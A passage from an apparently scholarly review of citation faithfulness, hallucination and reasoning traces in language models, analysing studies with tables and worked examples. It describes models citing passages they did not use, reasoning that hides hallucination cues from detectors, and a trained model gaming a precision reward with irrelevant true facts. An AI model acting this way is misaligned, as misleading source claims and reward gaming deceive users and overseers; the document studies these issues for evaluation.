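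A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the fact in the sources. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for numbers, such as years, that appeared in both a model's answer and its retrieved passages. They replaced the number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, the researchers counted the claim as coming from memory.

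On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 35 of 426 cases (8.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B in 70 of 446 (15.7%). Across six models, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. These rates count only the cases in which the model clearly gave one number or the other.

After the researchers changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1977 from memory and cited three passages. Answers from memory had citations about as often as answers that followed the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, all 35 answers from memory had at least one citation, compared with 96% of the others. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in judging whether the number came from the passages.

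The measured rate depends on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved it by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. Rejecting an implausible date is good judgment, and they acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They also found that the first version of the test overstated the problem because it left the true number visible in passage titles. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

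Abbas and colleagues argue that checking for support can't detect when a model answers from memory, because the model picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote. This is true of the Berlin example, but their experiment is a poor test of the claim. They changed the number in every passage, so answers from memory contradicted the passages they cited, and a good checker should have noticed. Their checkers performed no better than chance, which suggests that the checkers were bad at comparing numbers.

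### Removing documents

Other methods estimate how much each source contributed to an answer by removing sources from the input. The simplest, *leave-one-out*, removes one source at a time and records how much the probability of the original answer falls.

Removing a source to test whether the model used it fails when another source contains the same fact. Suppose a model has two pages that both say Harrison was president in May 1889. It gives "Harrison" a probability of 0.98 with both pages, 0.97 with either one alone, and 0.60 with neither. Removing one page lowers the probability by only 0.01, so each page seems unimportant, although together they raise it by 0.38. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) discusses the same problem in long documents that repeat a fact.

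One solution is to average over combinations of sources. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) does this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In the example, adding a page raises the probability by 0.37 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second. Each page therefore gets the average, 0.19, and the two scores add up to the full 0.38.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each sentence in the input influences the answer, without trying every combination of sentences. It removes a random selection of sentences, computes the probability that the model would still write the same answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the answer's log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence still present, and uses each weight as that sentence's influence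 score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random selections were enough to estimate the scores for an input of 98 sentences.

Later methods try to reduce the computation needed or learn more from each removal. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's probabilities for all possible tokens with and without it. This avoids fitting a formula, but if two sentences state the same fact, removing either one could still have little effect even when the model used that fact.

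Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that the method won't attribute an answer to any source if it came from memory. In the Harrison example, if the model gave the name a probability of 0.97 without any pages, both pages would score close to zero. But a model that could have answered from memory may still have taken the answer from the page. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested. When they changed the number in the passages, the model gave the changed number for 191 of those claims.

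This helps explain why removal methods did poorly when Abbas and colleagues used them to tell which answers came from memory and which came from the passages. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with all the passages and with none, and averaged 0.79. But even these mostly detected what the model already knew. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of these methods' scores fell from 0.78 to 0.65 on claims the model could make without the passages.

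Most of these methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens with and without the documents. The leading commercial models don't provide them, so their users can't apply those methods.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. *SOAR* (2026) points out that an agent gets the same reward whether it found the answer in its evidence or relied on internal knowledge.

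Khan and Bhuyan used their planting test to see whether this training affects citations anyway. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from it. All three had learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, though R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. For each question, the agents got the same five passages as the original model and couldn't search for more.

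None of the agents showed a detectable improvement. On Natural Questions, their attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. The agents were also working in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again. The results don't show how the agents cite when they choose their own searches.

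Researchers have proposed making citations part of the training reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) presents a reward that also depends on whether an agent's statements are factually grounded, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) mentions work that trains models to cite using rewards based on removing parts of the input. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. This would probably make citations less sensitive to copied words, but a model could learn to ignore planted phrases and still answer from memory.

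### Who needs a faithful citation

Abbas and colleagues argue that a page the model didn't use lacks "confirmatory power", even if it agrees with the claim. This seems wrong for a reader who opens the page, since a reliable page confirms the answer however the model produced it. The page may even be stronger evidence if the model didn't use it, because an answer copied from a page repeats any mistake on it.

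A model that already has an answer and searches for sources that match it may choose them selectively. Suppose the correct answer is "Harrison", but the model's training leads it to "Cleveland", and its search returns four pages that name Harrison and one that names Cleveland. If it cites only the Cleveland page, the citation supports the claim, and a reader who opens only that page will find the mistake confirmed. A model that had based its answer on the pages would more likely have answered "Harrison".

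Many readers also lack the expertise to judge a source even if they open it. Van Dort and Heuss are most concerned about such readers when they rely on AI for specialized information. Someone who asks about drug interactions may see a link to a medical paper and assume that the whole answer is based on it. That person needs the citation to be faithful as well as supported, and the uncited parts of the answer to come from the same source.

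Faithfulness also matters to organizations that supply their own documents. A company that changes its refund policy expects its chatbot's answers to change too, but a model that answers from memory might give the old policy and cite the new document. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a compliance decision should count as based on a paragraph only if removing the paragraph changes the decision. That rule is too strict when a second paragraph would justify the same decision, for the same reason that leave-one-out fails with two pages about Harrison.

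Knowing what influenced an answer can also help a reader find a mistake when no source supports the answer. If the model misread a sentence about the end of Cleveland's term, a search for supporting pages might find nothing, while an influence estimate could point to that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging its own answers when it saw only the most influential sentences instead of the whole input.

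Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. This would be more honest about where the answer came from, but readers would lose a link to a page that could confirm it.

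## Whether reasoning and retrieval reduce false answers

Researchers can compare a model's answers with and without reasoning traces or retrieved documents to see whether these reduce false statements, which tests of faithfulness don't show. The result can depend on how researchers count the questions the model declines to answer.

### Three ways to count false answers

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and either can abstain by saying "I don't know".

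| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 |
| Abstained | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 27% | 88% |

Model B is more accurate but states more than twice as many falsehoods. The last row measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Most of B's answers are right, though its 88% in that row could suggest that nearly everything it writes is false. Researchers have called each of these three shares a "hallucination rate".

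Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points, A scores 45 − 15*c* and B scores 60 − 35*c*. B is better when *c* is below 0.75, as in a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses. A is better when *c* is above 0.75, as with questions about drug doses.

### OpenAI's o3 and the dispute of 2025

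OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), a report on the models' tests and risks, set off a dispute about reasoning and hallucination. OpenAI compared these two reasoning models with an earlier one, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
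|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The card doesn't make clear whether the rates are percentages of all questions or only of those the model attempted. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the rates were calculated that way, accuracy and hallucination should add up to 100%, but for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. The rates are more likely percentages of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest.

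On that reading, o1 and o3 are very similar to models A and B. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. The share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from 25% to 36%. This could be simply because o3 attempted harder questions that o1 skipped. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

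News reports treated the doubling from 16% to 33% as a sign that reasoning models hallucinate more. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, doubted that the figure deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test and that the company seemed to have shared no further details about it. A more basic problem is that all three models are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show what effect reasoning has.

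Comparisons between generations of a model have the same problem. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But a new generation usually also differs in its training data and how readily it abstains, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement.

### How the training of a reasoning model matters

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they came from, or the closest available ones. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. Some were trained first to imitate example traces, then rewarded for correct answers to problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Others went through only one of these stages. The models answered from memory, and another model graded the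 answers. TriviaQA's questions are mostly easier than SimpleQA's.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then rewards | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then rewards | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Rewards only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
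| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Examples only | LLaMA-3.1-8B and its R1-trained version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Examples only | LLaMA-3.3-70B and its R1-trained version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that had gone through both training stages were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on both tests. The others usually did worse on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained in only one stage hallucinate more, but lower accuracy doesn't establish this, because a model can also lose accuracy by abstaining more or by getting stuck in its trace and never answering. Also, only Qwen3-32B was tested with reasoning switched on and off in the same model. In every other pair, the reasoning model had extra training, which may have changed its recall of facts as well as its reasoning.

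Results for reasoning were less favorable on long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measured *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. A program called VeriScore splits the answer into claims, searches Google for each one, and has a language model judge whether the results support it. Averaged over six sets of questions, precision was 44.7% for R1 and 55.0% for V3. It was 38.3% for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, and 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B.

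QwQ had lower precision than Qwen 2.5, but like model B, it made more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones. Its answers contained an average of 27.3 supported claims, compared with 21.9 for Qwen 2.5. R1 also had lower precision than V3, but its answers contained fewer supported claims, 27.0 compared with 30.7.

R1 did better than V3 on short questions and worse on long answers. These results are compatible because SimpleQA accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, so R1 could have given both more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can also include more or fewer doubtful details in a long answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factuality, and a reward for the right final number doesn't penalize a doubtful date in a biography.

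They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reason about factual questions. The reward for its main version was

R = F/(T + 1) + 0.1 × W

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one claim, which is true, scores 1/2 on the first term, while an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 9/11. The model therefore can't get a high score by stating a single safe fact.

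The formula includes the judge's preference because models could otherwise score well by listing correct facts that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Training for precision alone raised precision to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

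With the full reward, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A reasoning model therefore doesn't have to be less factual than the model it came from. But it's unclear whether the reasoning caused the improvement, because the original model wasn't trained with the same factuality rewards to answer without a trace. Both the training and the evaluation used versions of VeriScore, and no human checked the results.

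### Why a trace can help a model remember

A more direct test of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, without search. Most of the questions need only one fact, such as the year someone joined a hall of fame, so they require little step-by-step reasoning.

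They drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the right answer each time, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. If it can't produce the right answer, pass@100 is zero. Pass@k at a high *k* therefore shows whether the model can produce the right answer, even if it rarely does.

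Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gain was often larger at high *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, it nearly doubled. Questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few for a precise comparison. This suggests that the trace mostly helped the models recall facts.

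Part of the benefit came from having more tokens to compute with. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-try accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Writing the phrase only once helped less. In the 2023 test, rows of dots gave no benefit, and the results may differ because current models learn to reason during training. Adding filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,000 tokens, but performance declined from about 4,000.

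The content of the trace also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from traces like this one, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly, while filler of the same length didn't help. Across the two sets of questions, a short list of such facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect *factual priming*, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people.

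*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a group of models that includes newer ones from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

Reasoning models may not make full use of this ability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on factual questions with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved their recall of facts, although such models don't need it for mathematics or code. Training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions also improved recall.

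These experiments are good evidence that reasoning helps a model find right answers, but weaker evidence that it reduces wrong ones, because pass@k doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Users also usually see only one answer, and a model that finds the right one once in a hundred tries could well be wrong the other 99 times.

### How a trace can lead to a false answer

Yao and colleagues describe two faults in traces that produce wrong answers. One is *flaw repetition*, in which the model tries seemingly different approaches that all rely on the same mistaken idea. For the Eiffel Tower question, it might assume that a president elected in 1884 held office through the whole of 1889, then check its answer by counting the years forward, counting them backward, and listing the elections. Each check would confirm Cleveland, because none of them tests that assumption.

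The other fault is *think-answer mismatch*, where the final answer doesn't follow from the trace. For example, the model might conclude in its trace that the answer is Harrison and then write "Cleveland". Yao and colleagues link flaw repetition to both kinds of one-stage training, and they link mismatch to training with rewards alone. They think training with rewards alone teaches the format of reasoning without connecting the reasoning to the answer. They also found that one-stage models were worse calibrated, meaning that the probability a model gave its answer was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

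Recalling related facts creates a third risk, because the model can get those facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question, and dropped traces whose facts it couldn't verify. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, their other dataset, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

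Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. To allow for that, the researchers plotted, for each question, the share of right answers from hallucinated traces against the share from clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests a much smaller effect than the overall percentages do. Even this may overestimate the effect, because random variation in the clean shares, some based on as few as ten traces, would also flatten the line.

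A false fact in the reasoning trace is a warning sign that the final answer may be wrong, but there is limited evidence that it causes the wrong answer. For example, a model that has confused two people with the same name may get both the intermediate facts and the final answer wrong because of that confusion.

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a system kept only traces with verified facts. Accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Requiring only that the trace state some facts, true or not, gave more than half of each improvement. They see this filtering mainly as a guide for training. In a live service, the filter would need web search to check every fact, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

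### Questions that have no true answer

Asking about things that don't exist is a good way to test whether a model abstains, since every substantive answer is false. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Some prompts asked whether the thing exists, while others assumed it does and asked what it means, when it began, or where it is. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model didn't abstain.

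The table gives the rates for invented terms. The last three rows are reasoning models.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

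GPT-OSS almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether a made-up term existed, but it often invented a meaning or a place of origin when the question assumed that the term was real. A user who misremembers a drug interaction or a court case is likely to ask about it as if it were real.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. That was true of most of the models they tested, but Gemma 3, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rates on meaning, date and place. They also didn't compare either reasoning model with a matched non-reasoning version, so the difference may come from other parts of the models' training.

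The two GPT-OSS rows are a better comparison, because only the reasoning level changes. More reasoning lowered the rate for all four types of prompt, and the average fell from 46.6% to 29.4%. The rates also fell, though less, for invented names of events, places and works. Jung and Gonen suggest thinking tokens help because they aid recall. This would fit Gekhman and colleagues' results if a more thorough search of what a model has learned also makes it more likely to detect that the information is missing.

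The rates count only completed answers, and at the medium level the model often used up its tokens on the trace before answering. If the completed answers were mostly for easier cases, the medium level would look better than it is. A comparison of two settings on one 20-billion-parameter model also can't show that more reasoning always helps.

A low rate isn't always a good sign either. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on most invented terms, but it was also among the models more likely to abstain on common, real ones. Models also sometimes state falsehoods while abstaining. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer. In 23 of them, the model then made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information.

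### Fetching documents and having to cite them

A chatbot that searches before it answers has documents in its input, and often an instruction to cite them. Either could change how many false answers it gives. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs at least three versions of the same test. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
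|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Documents, no citations required | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Same documents, citations required | 68 | 12 | 20 |

Here the documents prevent 10 wrong answers, and the citation requirement prevents 8 more but also loses 4 right ones. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might attribute all 18 to the documents. The last two versions have to use identical documents, because a model required to cite may search for different pages.

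Requiring a model to give a source for each sentence might reduce false answers, because the model may leave out claims it can't source. But it may also make the same claims and attach the page that fits best, the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. Counting abstentions separately would help distinguish these two outcomes. If the requirement works by making the model more cautious, wrong answers should fall and abstentions should rise, as in the last row.

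Search results can help a model abstain from questions it can't answer. Jung and Gonen observed informally, without reporting rates, that the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude apps, which search the web before answering, often abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare concepts that do exist, since a few weak matches may be enough for the model to answer. In languages other than English, they expect models to wrongly abstain on real concepts because the search finds too little. Some hospitals and security agencies can't allow web searches.

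Gekhman and colleagues' fact checker also suggests that search helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote false facts in its traces when it worked from memory. When the same model could search, it judged whether such facts were true, and people who checked a small sample of its verdicts found almost all of them right. The sample left out facts on which the model gave no verdict, and checking a stated fact is easier than finding an answer. The result shows how well a model can use search to check one narrow claim when it is allowed to abstain.

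Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Abbas and colleagues put false numbers into the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B usually gave the false number even when it could have given the right one from memory. This is close to a worst case, because every passage that contained the number had the same error. But publishers do sometimes repeat a false claim across many sites, as the Pravda network does.

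Search should help when the retrieved pages are more likely to be right than the model's memory. Let *m* be the chance that the model's memory is right, *p* the chance that the pages are right, and *f* the chance that the model follows the pages when they disagree with its memory. If the model always answers, and whether the pages are right is independent of whether its memory is right, its accuracy with search is roughly *fp* + (1 − *f*)*m*. This is higher than *m* whenever *p* is higher than *m*. For obscure facts, such as those in SimpleQA, memory is often wrong, so even mediocre pages would help. If many sites repeat a myth about a well-known fact, search could make the answer worse.

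The formula leaves out misreading, which can produce a false answer from a good page. Oumi found errors in Google's AI Overviews even though they use search. But its test doesn't show how much search helped, because it didn't also have Gemini answer the same questions from memory.

### When reasoning makes errors harder to detect

Reasoning can reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for software to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *hallucination detectors*, programs that score how likely an answer is to be false. Some detectors use the model's internal state or token probabilities. Others ask the model how certain it is, or generate several answers and check whether they agree.

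In a first experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a prompt to reason. The table shows the results on MMLU. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model was among the options, from 0 to 100. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Entropy | Detection score |
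|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 80.8% | 46.9 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 91.6% | 21.4 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Direct | 54.6% | 80.7 | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 77.4% | 10.6 | 64.2% |

Both models became more accurate and much more confident, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. With reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more confident than Llama even though it made more mistakes. This makes sense because once a trace has concluded that the answer is C, the next token is almost certain to be C, whether or not the argument was good.

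The main experiment combined eight detectors with four models, three reasoning prompts, four sets of tasks and two ways of grading answers, for 768 combinations. Detection got worse in 440 of them, or 57%. About half would get worse by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the overall effect is modest. It varied between detectors, and SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which uses the model to check its own answers, got worse in 68 of its 96 combinations.

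Cheng and colleagues consider detectors that compare several answers more robust. The counts support this for one such detector, EigenScore, which got worse in exactly half of its combinations. Another, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, got worse in 56 of 96, about the same share as the detectors overall.

One example shows how a trace can mislead a detector. A model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, which was *The Kentuckian*. With a reasoning prompt, it added that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty in the wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. In further samples, the right film came up in 3 of 15 answers for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. A detector that compares answers can pick up this disagreement, which can't be seen from the model's stated certainty alone.

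Cheng and colleagues say that reasoning obscures the signs of a hallucination, but selection may explain part of the effect. If reasoning corrects the model's low-confidence mistakes, those that remain will mostly be high-confidence ones, which were already hard to detect. Tracking the same wrong answers before and after the reasoning prompt would help separate the two explanations.

Reasoning can also reduce the number of undetected errors even if it makes the detector worse. On MMLU, Llama's wrong answers fell from about 192 to 84 per 1,000 questions with reasoning. Suppose a detector caught 70% of the errors without reasoning and only 50% with it. It would miss about 58 errors without reasoning and 42 with it, although each error would be more likely to go undetected with reasoning.

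Most of the models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the detectors need access to a model's internal state, so Cheng and colleagues couldn't run them on the widely used commercial models.

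## How traces and explanations change readers' judgement

Most people can't run hallucination detectors, so they judge an answer by what is on the screen. The careless arithmetic in the trace for "Grover Cleveland" might help a reader notice the mistake, or the trace might persuade a reader who would otherwise have doubted the answer. Researchers need the right measure to find out which effect is more common.

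### Why reported trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI system, but trust is only useful if it is higher when the system is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust in it after each one. The participants who were doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore accepted more advice when they trusted the AI more, whether the advice was right or wrong.

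Trust ratings may also miss differences in the quality of explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw one response at a time. Participants rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than responses with genuine ones.

A better method is to record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In the invented numbers below, half of the answers are right.

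| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Display A | 75% | 57% | 66% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Display B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Display A makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, so they would probably rate it highly in a survey about trust. Display B doesn't change how many answers people accept overall, but it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

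The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people make yes-or-no judgments. If R is the share of right answers that readers accept and W is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about −1 for 16%. *Discrimination*, d′, is zero when readers accept wrong answers as often as right ones, and rises as they accept a larger share of right answers or a smaller share of wrong ones. *Acceptance bias*, c, is negative when readers lean toward accepting answers and positive when they lean toward rejecting them.

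The share of correct judgments depends on how often the AI is right, so it can't replace these measures. When half of the AI's answers are right, readers judge 60% of all answers correctly without a display and 59% with display A. If the AI were right 90% of the time, display A would raise that share from 60% to 72%. The share would rise because readers accept more answers with display A and most answers would be right, even though readers would be no better at spotting errors.

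### Judging exam answers with and without a trace

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

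The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the raw trace, a summary of it, or one of two post-hoc explanations. The one-sided explanation argued that the answer was correct, while the two-sided explanation gave reasons for and against it. The paper reports the acceptance rates in the table below, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

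| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

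People who saw the raw trace accepted almost 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of the wrong ones. These results don't fit the abstract, which calls reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen to about 70%. The abstract's description fits the one-sided explanation a little better, but that explanation also raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

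Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group shown only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. They nevertheless conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust and that only two-sided explanations reduced it. They attribute the 47.3% to the participants' limited knowledge, which is probably right, but the other groups had the same limitation, so the comparison is still fair.

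Both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the summary's effect on wrong answers was only about 3 points. The paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that did both.

All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were so small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments and, judging from the percentages, two of the groups seem to have had 24 people rather than 25. The difference in d′ between the raw trace and the answer alone is 0.42, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.9, assuming all judgments are independent. The data therefore fit anything from a slight harm to a large benefit.

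Palod and colleagues found that the two-sided explanation led to significantly more correct judgments than the answer alone (p = 0.032) in a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems. In a simpler comparison, the difference was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. They did not test the trace directly against the answer alone, but the trace led to almost the same share of correct judgments as the two-sided explanation, so any evidence that the two-sided explanation helps is about equally good evidence that the trace does.

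### Readers who know the subject

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows the share of correct judgments for each level of familiarity.

| What readers saw | Knew it immediately | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
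| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
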